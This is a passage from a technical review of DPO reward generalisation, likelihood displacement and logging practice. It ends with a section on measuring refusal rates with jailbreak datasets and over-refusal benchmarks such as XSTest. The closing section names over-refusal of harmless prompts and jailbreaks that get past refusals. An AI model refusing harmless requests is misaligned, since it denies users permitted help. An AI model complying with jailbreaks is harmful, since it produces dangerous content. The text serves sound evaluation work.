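The implicit reward had no difficulty with new prompts, but it reversed nearly every ranking when the responses were reworded. This pattern held for all the learning rates and values of β that the researchers tried. They also tested the maximum-margin separator on the initial models' representations. It ordered all of the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% for the base models, which fits the explicit reward's success.

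An accuracy of 2% is far below the chance accuracy in Theorem 2. One possible explanation is that synonyms compete for probability. After "My response would be", training may make "yes" more probable and "certainly" less probable. After "I lean toward", it may make "no" less probable and "nope" more probable. The paraphrased agreement, "certainly", would then lose reward, and the paraphrased disagreement, "nope", would gain it.

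The near-total reversal may also have a simpler explanation. Half of the original rejected responses begin with "My", and so do both of the paraphrased chosen ones. If the model learned to make "My" less probable as an opening word, it would lower the reward of every paraphrased agreement. The implicit reward would still depend on exact tokens, but the reversal would be partly an accident of wording. The experiment has two paraphrases on each side, so it has only four possible combinations of sentences, however many prompts it uses. Other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy nearer 50%, or above it.

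### Experiments on chat and mathematics data

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another used 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Both kinds of reward reached an average training accuracy above 99.3%.

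The researchers sorted their test sets into three groups. In-distribution pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. Under a token-level shift, the content was similar but the wording differed. Under a domain shift, the task itself was different. These are the average accuracies over the six models and three seeds:

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
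| UltraFeedback | In-distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | In-distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward trained on RewardMATH is the clearest example of a reward that fits its own dataset well but scores near chance on another. It correctly ordered 97.2% of new pairs from RewardMATH, but only 51.5% of the mathematics pairs from RewardBench. A developer who checked only the held-out accuracy would have missed this failure.

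The explicit reward scored 98.8% on the same RewardBench pairs, but models this small are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics from 1,000 examples. Correct and incorrect solutions may differ in style in the same way in both datasets, and the explicit reward may have learned that difference. RewardBench also contains different problems and solutions, so the comparison changes more than the wording.

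For UltraFeedback, the researchers could change the wording alone. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and kept the original labels. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one did not preserve the meaning.

| UltraFeedback test responses | Explicit reward | Implicit reward | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.2% | 64.6% | 10.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 10.8 |
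| French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 2.9 |
| Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 5.0 |

The explicit reward was more accurate on all four versions, but its accuracy fell at least as much as the implicit reward's when the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of each by between 6 and 7 points. Translation, which replaces nearly every word, lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit reward's by only 3 to 4. If reliance on exact tokens fully explained the implicit reward's failures, translation should have lowered its accuracy most.

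Razin and colleagues point out that new in-distribution responses are also worded differently from the training responses, so the implicit reward already loses some accuracy on the original test set. This explains why its accuracy started lower, but not why translation barely reduced it further, unless the remaining accuracy came from features that survive translation, such as length or formatting. The token-level account therefore has strong support from the theory and the Persona test, but weaker support from these chat results.

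The 10.6-point gap on the original responses also contrasts with the equal in-distribution accuracy that Lin and colleagues found. Training-set size is a likely reason, since Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback samples and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. A larger set expresses each preference in more ways, which should help a reward that depends on tokens. An accuracy of 64.6% is also close to what Chittepu and colleagues measured for DPO with a small training set.

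Under domain shift, the implicit reward did better than the explicit reward only on some test sets. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics and 83.0% on RewardBench code, compared with 51.3% and 75.4% for the explicit reward. Both scored about 59% on RewardMATH. After training on RewardMATH, the implicit reward again led on code, by 74.0% to 60.4%, but both scored between 43% and 49% on the UltraFeedback pairs. Those scores are hard to distinguish from chance because each test set has only 200 pairs.

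Oddly, the implicit reward ranked RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly far more often after training on chat (73.7%) than after training on mathematics (51.5%). The explicit reward did better after training on mathematics. Training on related material evidently does not make an implicit reward reliable on a subject, and it may replace a useful tendency of the original model with one that fits only the training solutions. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards sometimes generalise better.

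### Whether generating good answers is the harder task

A rival explanation is that a DPO model has to generate responses as well as score them. If writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one, a model that must do both might learn to judge less well than one trained only to judge. Lin and colleagues cite this conjecture from earlier work as a possible reason for their results.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can judge responses accurately without being able to generate correct ones. Such a model can be built by multiplying the reference model's probabilities for all correct responses by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1. Every correct response then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every incorrect one, which gives perfect reward accuracy. But the total probability of a correct response grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$,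 which is about 3,000 when β = 0.1 and the reward margin δ is 0.8. If the reference model answered correctly once in a billion attempts, the new model would do so at most about three times in a million.

They then tested a task with a large difference between checking and finding. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one efficiently in every large graph. Each prompt described a graph with ten vertices. The chosen response listed the vertices in an order that forms such a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not. The researchers trained both kinds of reward from Pythia 1B on 1,000 pairs and tested them on 200:

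| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate than the explicit one, although its model never produced a correct cycle. The researchers sampled one answer for each of the 1,200 graphs in each of three runs, so the true success rate is probably below 0.1%. The result refutes the claim that a model must learn to generate correct answers before its implicit reward can distinguish them from incorrect ones. It also fits the token-level account, because the chosen, rejected and test responses all use the same ten numbers in the same format.

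Razin and colleagues' objection concerns accuracy at ordering pairs. The experiment does not show that the difficulty of generation is harmless to DPO in general, and they accept that it may help explain why models trained with RLHF sometimes write better answers than models trained with DPO.

They also tested two other differences between the rewards, using Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback. An explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished response, whereas an implicit reward also uses the representations after each partial response. An explicit reward that averaged over all these representations performed much like the ordinary explicit reward. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, but removing this term left the same weakness, so the reference model is not the cause.

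The researchers also tested a third kind of reward. They gave a language model the prompt and response, asked whether the answer was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This is also a token probability, but the response is part of the input and its individual tokens are not scored. After training on RewardMATH, this reward scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. The failure therefore seems to come from scoring the response by its own tokens, since using a language model's probabilities as a reward is evidently not enough to cause it.

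### DPO rewards on a 2026 benchmark

Implicit rewards also score near chance on *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark in which the same response can be right for one prompt and wrong for another. Zhou and Li had language models write four responses to each task in different styles, such as terse and formal or long and casual, and then created a prompt for each response that makes it the best choice. One of the 1,097 sets of responses contains definitions of armed robbery for a legal document and for a workshop with teenagers.

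Each response is the right answer to its own prompt and a wrong answer to the other three. A reward that ignored the prompt would therefore score exactly 50% on pairs, whatever it had learned about general quality. These are the results for two released DPO models and two explicit reward models:

| Reward | Pairs ordered correctly | Best of four chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
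| Tülu 3 8B, implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B, explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Skywork Reward V2 (Qwen3 8B), explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Chance | 50% | 25% |

The two Tülu 3 models are the fairest comparison because they share the same underlying language model. But Zhou and Li tested released models rather than training both kinds of reward on the same pairs, so the 7-point gap may partly reflect different training data.

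Length may also contribute to the low implicit scores, because Zhou and Li sum the implicit reward over tokens. Responses written to be terse average 528 tokens and those written to be verbose average 1,117, so a uniform shift of 0.01 nats per token would move the longer total by about 6 nats more than the shorter one. Such a shift favours the same response under every prompt, which pulls accuracy towards 50%.

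The benchmark also contains three wordings of every prompt. The two DPO models ranked all four responses the same way for all three wordings 59% and 56% of the time, close to the best explicit reward's 60%. This is consistent with the Persona result, because Zhou and Li reworded only the prompts, not the responses. In the formula for the implicit reward, the prompt affects only the hidden representations and the predicted probabilities, while the term that checks for identical tokens compares only the responses.

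## How margins grow while the preferred response becomes less likely

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the reward margin. The margin's size shows how far training has separated the two responses, but not which response's probability changed. DPO often makes both responses less likely, and the margin grows because the rejected response's probability falls further. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes this as a tendency to drive both probabilities to zero.

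### The two changes behind a reward margin

The reward margin combines the changes in the two log-probabilities since the reference model:

$$\Delta_w = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad \Delta_l = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}, \qquad \text{reward margin} = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

The loss depends only on the difference, so adding the same number to both changes makes no difference to it. At β = 0.1, these three pairs have the same loss:

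| Change in chosen (nats) | Change in rejected (nats) | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −6 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| +12 | +4 | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| −10 | −18 | 0.8 | 0.371 |

The first row is the worked pair from earlier. In the third row, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable. Both responses can also become more probable, as in the second row. In the sample log from Thinking Machines' DPO guide, both average implicit rewards were positive, so both log-probabilities had risen on average.

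The strength of the update on a pair is βσ(−margin), where margin means the reward margin, and the σ factor shrinks as the model learns the pair. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ξ-DPO* that β therefore does more than scale the gradient. Their analysis concerns SimPO, but DPO has the same factor. For a pair whose log-probability margin has improved by 8 nats, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the strength from 0.031 to 0.009. If the margin has instead worsened by 8 nats, the same change raises the strength from 0.069 to 0.49. A larger β thus makes updates fade sooner on well-separated pairs and strengthens them on pairs that are getting worse.

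Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how unevenly the σ factor spreads training across pairs. They added up the factor for each of 1,000 pairs over whole runs on UltraFeedback. After one epoch (one pass over the data), the top tenth of pairs had about 11% of the total, close to an even share. After three epochs, it had 52% for Llama 3 8B and 44% for Mistral 7B. The response probabilities in pairs with almost no weight can still change, because training on the other pairs updates the same network.

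### A trace over 1,000 epochs

Sasaki and Sato also trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF and recorded the average log-probabilities of both responses:

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen minus rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between epochs 1 and 1,000, the average log-probability margin grew by 116.9 nats, which would add about 11.7 to the average reward margin at β = 0.1. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61.1 nats, a factor of roughly $10^{26}$ in probability. The margin grew because the average for the rejected responses fell further, by 178.0 nats.

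The model was trained on these pairs, so poor generalisation cannot explain the fall. The chosen responses became less probable even though the loss acted on them directly a thousand times. Their log-probability fell by about 0.34 nats per epoch up to epoch 100 and by about 0.03 per epoch after that, as one would expect if the σ factor was shrinking on most pairs.

The direction of these changes can carry over to an ordinary run, but their sizes do not, because a thousand passes over 100 pairs is far from normal practice. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both log-probabilities falling on HH-RLHF with Pythia 410M as soon as DPO starts after supervised fine-tuning, while the gap between them widens. Not every model follows this pattern. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plot both log-probabilities for two models trained on summaries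 of Reddit posts. On evaluation pairs, both fell for Llama 3 8B but rose overall for Mistral 7B.

### Likelihood displacement in one-word answers

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave this effect its usual name, likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while training lowers the loss. Since the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, some other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if these are as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

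Earlier work had blamed limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the supervised stage before DPO. To rule out most of these, they trained on one prompt at a time, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The prompts came from the Persona dataset of agree-or-disagree questions. For each setting they made ten runs with different prompts and recorded the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training:

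| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | "yes", "Yes" after a space |

In the last row, which looks the worst, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer. The rows with similar answers are more serious, because when Razin and colleagues trained a model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", often rose sharply. They found similar behaviour when they skipped the supervised stage and when they used IPO instead of DPO.

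The cause lies in how the model turns its hidden representation $h$ into probabilities through the output matrix, which has a row $U_v$ for each token $v$. To widen the margin, a training step moves $h$ in the direction $d = U_{y_w} - U_{y_l}$. If only $h$ changes, every token's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\langle U_v, d\rangle - \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\langle U_z, d\rangle$$

The second term is the same for all tokens, so the tokens whose rows align best with $d$ gain the most. When the chosen and rejected tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels out of $d$, and what is left may point in an entirely different direction.

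A constructed example with three tokens shows this. Let the first number in each row stand roughly for agreement, and the second for mildness.

| Token | Row $U_v$ | Probability before | $\langle U_v, d\rangle$ | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (−2, 1) | 60% | −1 | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (−3, 0) | 10% | −3 | 7% |
| Yes | (2, 1) | 30% | +3 | 40% |

Here $d = (1, 1)$, and the last column shows the result of moving $h$ by $0.1d$. "No" is milder and less negative than "Never". Moving $h$ in that direction favours "Yes", which is as mild as "No" and far less negative. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, so the loss falls, even though both answers lose probability to "Yes".

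Yuan and colleagues (a different group from the one that clipped the reference margin) prove that a one-word chosen answer always becomes more likely if $h$ is fixed and only the output matrix is trained. A training step then raises the chosen token's row, lowers the rejected token's row and leaves the other rows unchanged. Displacement in one-word answers therefore depends on changes to the hidden representation. It need not happen even when the whole network can change. When Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen answer became more likely.

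### Gradient entanglement in longer responses

For responses of any length, Yuan and colleagues describe the same problem through gradients. The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises that log-probability fastest. A DPO step moves the weights along the chosen response's gradient, $g_w$, minus the rejected response's gradient, $g_l$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

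$$\text{chosen: } C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \text{rejected: } C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is the learning rate times βσ(−margin). Each change contains the inner product of the two gradients, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The margin changes by $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The chosen response gains only if $\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds the inner product, and the rejected one falls only if $\|g_l\|^2$ does.

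Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and the inner product is 5. In units of $C$, the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 4, so the margin grows by 3. If the inner product were 2, the chosen response would gain 2 and the rejected one would lose 7. Yuan and colleagues often observed a larger gradient for the rejected response, which makes a fall in both more likely than a rise in both.

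Shared wording raises the inner product. Yuan and colleagues analysed pairs that differ in one word in the middle, such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". In their simplified model, a DPO step leaves the tokens before the differing word unchanged and makes the chosen word more probable, but it makes the tokens after that word less probable, even in the chosen response. For example, if the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 90% after "positive" and 60% after "negative", the upward push in the chosen response is 0.1 and the downward push in the rejected one is 0.4, because each push is proportional to one minus the token's probability. Much of the downward push carries over to the chosen response because the two contexts are similar.

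Yuan and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment fits this. The chosen response lost probability when it was "Positive sentiment", and lost more when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", which shares more words with the rejected response after the point where they differ. However, the measured gradients in both runs still satisfied the condition under which the chosen response should gain probability. They attribute the mismatch to their formula, which holds only for very small steps. The experiment supports the role of shared words better than it supports the exact condition.

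### Finding the pairs that cause displacement

Computing two gradients for every pair in a large dataset is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the hidden representations from which the model predicts each token of a response, giving one vector $S_w$ for the chosen response and another, $S_l$, for the rejected one:

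$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2$$

The score makes the same comparison as the entanglement formula, but with hidden representations in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. The exact theory multiplies each inner product by a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients were mostly positive in practice, so the score sets them all to 1.

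To test it, Razin and colleagues scored every pair in UltraFeedback and took five subsets of 512 pairs, from the lowest scores to the highest. They used DPO to train a separate copy of each of three models on each subset. For all three models, ranking the subsets by score gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. Chosen responses became more likely after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and much less likely after training on the highest-scoring ones. Two other measures of similarity did not predict displacement. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and the other compared only the final hidden representations. Shared words may explain displacement in nearly identical sentences, but they were not a reliable sign of which pairs caused it in ordinary chat data.

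Length may account for part of the score's success. For Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden representations were positive, so longer responses contribute more positive terms. If every representation were the same unit vector, the score would be $n_w(n_l - n_w)$, where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. A pair with a 100-token chosen response and a 120-token rejected one would score +2,000, and swapping the lengths would give −2,400. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often have longer rejected responses. Neither of the two rival measures isolates length, so the test does not show how much the score adds beyond a simple comparison of lengths. Razin's team uses a length-normalised version to filter data, and applied it to safety training, where displacement of probability from one refusal to another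 answer can lower the refusal rate.

### Where the lost probability goes

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) looked for responses that gain probability as the preferred response loses it. They trained small Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked many kinds of response, including the original pair, rephrasings by ChatGPT, answers to other prompts and random strings of words. Every kind they tracked became less probable during DPO.

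The probability had moved to the tokens that the model already considered most likely. At each position in the chosen response, Ren and Sutherland took the model's most probable next token, then added up the log-probabilities of these tokens. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. It isn't the log-probability of any one answer the model would write, because each prediction is based on the earlier tokens of the chosen response. The rise shows that the model's predictions had become much more concentrated, which could make its text repetitive.

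They call the mechanism the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of one token raises the score of every other token before normalisation, by an amount proportional to its current probability. The most probable token gains the most, and after normalisation the others may lose. In this constructed example, one large step pushes down a token that was already unlikely:

| Token | Before | After |
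|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% |
| D (pushed down) | 1% | 0.2% |

D could lose at most one percentage point, so most of A's ten-point gain came from B and C. If B were the preferred answer, its probability would have fallen by almost a third. The effect is strongest when the rejected token is already unlikely, which is common when the pairs come from people or other models and less common when the policy generates its own.

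The table leaves out the upward push on the chosen response. If B and D compete at the same position after the same text, the push on the chosen token exactly cancels the squeeze, so the only changes are a higher score for B and a lower one for D. Once the two responses diverge, their later tokens follow different text and the push no longer cancels the squeeze. Squeezing therefore mainly explains the cases with long responses, while the geometry of the output matrix explains the one-word cases.

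*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the continued fall to squeezing that intensifies as the rejected response grows less likely. The σ factor should counteract this, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that it is often too weak to do so when the rejected response is already easy to reject. The GPT-2 trace is consistent with both effects, since the fall slowed greatly after epoch 100 but did not stop.

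Some decline needs no special mechanism. *MaPPO* (2025) recounts an argument by Rafailov and co-workers that rests on an identity about averages. If responses $y$ come from the reference model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \leq 0$$

Any change to the policy therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses. If developers have fine-tuned the reference model on the chosen responses until it closely imitates them, those responses are roughly a sample of its own, and their average log-probability must fall. Ren and Sutherland did find a steeper fall after longer supervised fine-tuning. But *MaPPO* overstates the conclusion by calling it inevitable. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each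 and DPO moves them to 80% and 20%, the average log-probability falls by 0.22 nats while the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 0.47.

### What the remedies do to the margin

A common remedy adds a supervised term to the loss, which rewards a high log-probability for the chosen response regardless of the rejected one. In the entanglement formula, this gives $g_w$ more weight than $g_l$. Taking the earlier example, with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the changes for different relative weights are:

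| Weight on $g_w$ relative to $g_l$ | Chosen | Rejected | Log-probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 1.5 | +1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +15 | +16 | −1 |

A moderate supervised term raises the log-probability of the chosen response but slows margin growth. A strong one also raises the log-probability of the rejected response and can even shrink the margin. The weight on the chosen response relative to the rejected one rises during training, because the σ factor shrinks the DPO part of the gradient but not the supervised coefficient. With β = 0.1 and a supervised coefficient of 0.05, this ratio is 2 at the start and about 5.2 once the reward margin reaches 2. The added term is expected to reduce the final margin, so a smaller margin in such a run doesn't show that the model learned less. In the runs of Yuan and colleagues, all four methods with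 an explicit bonus for the chosen response consistently raised its log-probability.

DPO-Positive, or DPOP, applies its penalty only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference value. In the form given by *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), it replaces the reward margin inside σ with

$$\beta\big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Consider the pair whose chosen response lost 10 nats and whose rejected one lost 18. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the expression is −0.2 instead of 0.8, and the loss is 0.798 instead of 0.371. The pair still has a positive reward margin, but the loss treats it as unlearned. A log that reports the penalised expression as the margin would not be comparable with one from ordinary DPO.

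*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tests a penalty on any change in the combined likelihood of the two responses, measured by their per-token geometric means. To widen the margin and avoid the penalty, the model has to shift likelihood from the rejected response to the chosen one. On UltraFeedback, the likelihood of chosen responses stayed roughly the same throughout training. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method improved the AlpacaEval 2 score by a relative 20% or more and general benchmarks by more than 9%. The method also changes the DPO loss to use per-token averages, so the penalty may not be the only cause of these results.

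Fan and colleagues replace the margin with the ratio $(a_w - a_l)/|a_w + a_l|$, which they train towards a target. Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses. In the ratio's gradient, the chosen response has $a_l/a_w$ times the weight of the rejected one. With averages of −1.0 and −1.5, that is 1.5, so the ratio acts somewhat like a supervised term once the pair is in the right order. In their plots, the chosen reward rises steadily and the rejected one falls, whereas both fall under AlphaDPO, a variant of SimPO. Separation depends on the difference between the rewards, not their direction, so the fall in both does not imply weaker separation, although Fan and colleagues read it that way.

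Ren and Sutherland fine-tune on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering their probability. Before DPO, this model's answers were slightly worse than those of a model fine-tuned only on chosen responses. After four epochs of DPO, its answers won 69% of the comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. After six epochs, the figures were 67% and 54%. The benefit appears with both judges, but its size depends heavily on the judge.

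Removing high-CHES pairs requires no change to the loss function, but it discards data. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference may hold useful local information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly.

### Why an average margin misleads

Even without displacement, a mean reward margin can give the wrong picture. Take ten pairs, four with a margin of +6, one with +0.2 and five with −0.3:

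| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | 50% |
| Mean reward margin | 2.27 |
| Median reward margin | −0.05 |
| Mean loss | 0.488 |

Half the pairs have moved the wrong way, even though the mean is high enough to suggest that the model separates pairs well and the loss is well below its starting value of 0.693. The four large margins account for nearly all of the mean. If those four grew from 6 to 8, the mean would rise by 35%, accuracy would stay the same and the loss would fall by less than 0.001. Such uneven growth is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that margins grew mostly on pairs the model already ranked correctly. The mean can also be negative when most margins are positive. For example, nine pairs at +0.2 and one at −6 give an accuracy of 90% and a mean of −0.42.

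An ordinary training log can be used to check how much the margins vary between pairs. If all ten pairs had the mean margin of 2.27, the loss would be $-\log\sigma(2.27) = 0.098$. Any variation in the margins around that mean would raise the loss. The actual loss is five times as high, so the margins vary widely.

### What to log

The quantities needed to detect these problems are already available when the code computes the loss. Continuing the earlier Python:

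```python
chosen_change = policy_chosen_logps - ref_chosen_logps
rejected_change = policy_rejected_logps - ref_rejected_logps
margins = beta * (chosen_change - rejected_change)

share_displaced = (chosen_change < 0).float().mean()
levels = torch.tensor([0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95])
margin_quantiles = torch.quantile(margins.float().cpu(), levels)
```

The averages of `chosen_change` and `rejected_change` show which response moved. Implicit rewards are these changes multiplied by β, so a negative average reward for chosen responses means displacement. The share of displaced pairs is also worth recording, because a few long responses can dominate the average. The quantiles would reveal the ten-pair case through a median near zero and an upper end at 6. The quantiles are more reliable over a whole evaluation set than over a single batch of 8 pairs.

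Per-token changes show whether the fall is broad or concentrated. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* found that, after DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the largest fall within a response was typically around 10 nats. Chance variation would not produce a fall this large. If the changes followed a normal distribution with 95% of them within 2.5 nats, the largest fall among 300 tokens would be about 3.6 nats.

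A few such outliers can reverse the sign of the total. A 200-token response in which 199 tokens gain 0.02 nats each and one loses 10 becomes about 6 nats less probable. This helps explain how DPO can improve a model's writing while its chosen responses lose probability. Useful values to log are the median change per token, the largest fall in each response and the token where it occurred. If the same token keeps appearing, such as an opening word or an end-of-text marker, the cause may be formatting rather than content. The log-probability of the most probable token at each position, which Ren and Sutherland tracked, shows whether predictions are becoming too concentrated and can be computed without an extra run of the model.

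These values are more informative when logged separately for training pairs and held-out pairs. If the probability of chosen responses falls on the training pairs, the updates that raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one are interfering with each other, as in the GPT-2 trace. If it rises on training pairs and falls on held-out pairs, the model may be learning particular wordings. Measuring the probability of rephrased training responses can help check for this. In Ren and Sutherland's runs, rephrased chosen responses lost probability faster than the originals but more slowly than rephrased rejected responses, so the margin on rephrased pairs still grew. This is a much milder result than the near-total reversal on the four Persona paraphrases.

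## What the refusal rate measures and how it moves under preference training

Log-probabilities can show that a chosen response has become less likely, but not which answers have become more likely instead. In safety training, the chosen response is often a refusal, and the answer that gains probability may be harmful. The refusal rate can reveal such a change because it measures how often the model declines when it writes its own answers.

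### Prompts, sampling and judges

A model may refuse a plainly worded request but comply when the same request comes inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past refusals. Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built a dataset called Egida from 2,949 dangerous requests and 20 styles of jailbreak, with 61,830 prompts in total. A refusal rate on the plain requests would not be comparable with one on the full set.

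Studies of jailbreaks usually report an attack success rate, the share of answers that are unsafe. Subtracting it from 100% gives the share of safe answers, not the refusal rate, because a model can also respond safely with general safety advice or nonsense.

Sampling settings also affect the result. At a temperature of 1, the model samples from its own probabilities, while at 0 it always picks the most probable next token. Suppose the first token decides whether an answer refuses or complies, and training raises the chance of refusing from 40% to 60% on every prompt in the test set:

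| Temperature | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

The change in the model is the same in all three rows. Measurements at temperature 0 can therefore exaggerate a small change near 50% or miss a large one that does not cross 50%.

A person or program must then classify each answer as a refusal or not. The easiest method is to search for set phrases. The list that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used includes "I cannot" and "I apologize", but also "I don't", "unethical" and "harm reduction", all of which can appear in a helpful answer. They warn that a model that often begins with "I'm sorry" may look overly cautious even when it goes on to help. A search limited to the opening words would also miss some refusals, such as one of their sample answers, which opens with a warning header that the jailbreak demanded and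 refuses only on the next line.

A classifier, a model trained to label answers, avoids some of these errors. The Egida study labelled answers as safe or unsafe with Llama Guard 3, which agreed with individual human raters 77.7% of the time. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say this is higher than the 75.5% agreement among the raters themselves, but that figure appears to require all three raters of an answer to agree, which is a stricter test. In their appendix, all three agreed on 72.6% of 1,000 answers and exactly two agreed on another 24.7%. Two raters therefore agreed about 81% of the time on average, slightly more often than a rater agreed with Llama Guard.

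A judge with a constant error rate makes changes in the refusal rate look smaller than they are. If it mislabels 22% of refusals and 22% of other answers, a true rise from 30% to 60% appears as a rise from 39% to 56%. Error rates that change during training are more misleading. If a model learns to begin its helpful answers with an apology, a phrase search will count more refusals even though the model declines no more often than before.

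### Refusals of harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a set of harmful prompts, so an evaluation also needs the refusal rate on harmless prompts. Suppose training multiplies a model's odds of refusing by four on every prompt. A refusal rate of 80% on harmful prompts becomes 94%, and a rate of 4% on harmless prompts becomes 14%. Looking only at the harmful prompts, a reader could mistake this general increase in refusals for an improvement in recognising danger.

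XSTest, a widely used benchmark for over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Some of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) used XSTest to compare several training methods, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. The DPO variants started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and used the same dataset, which separately labels the more helpful and the safer response in each pair. SafeRLHF in the table is a form of RLHF with an added safety constraint.

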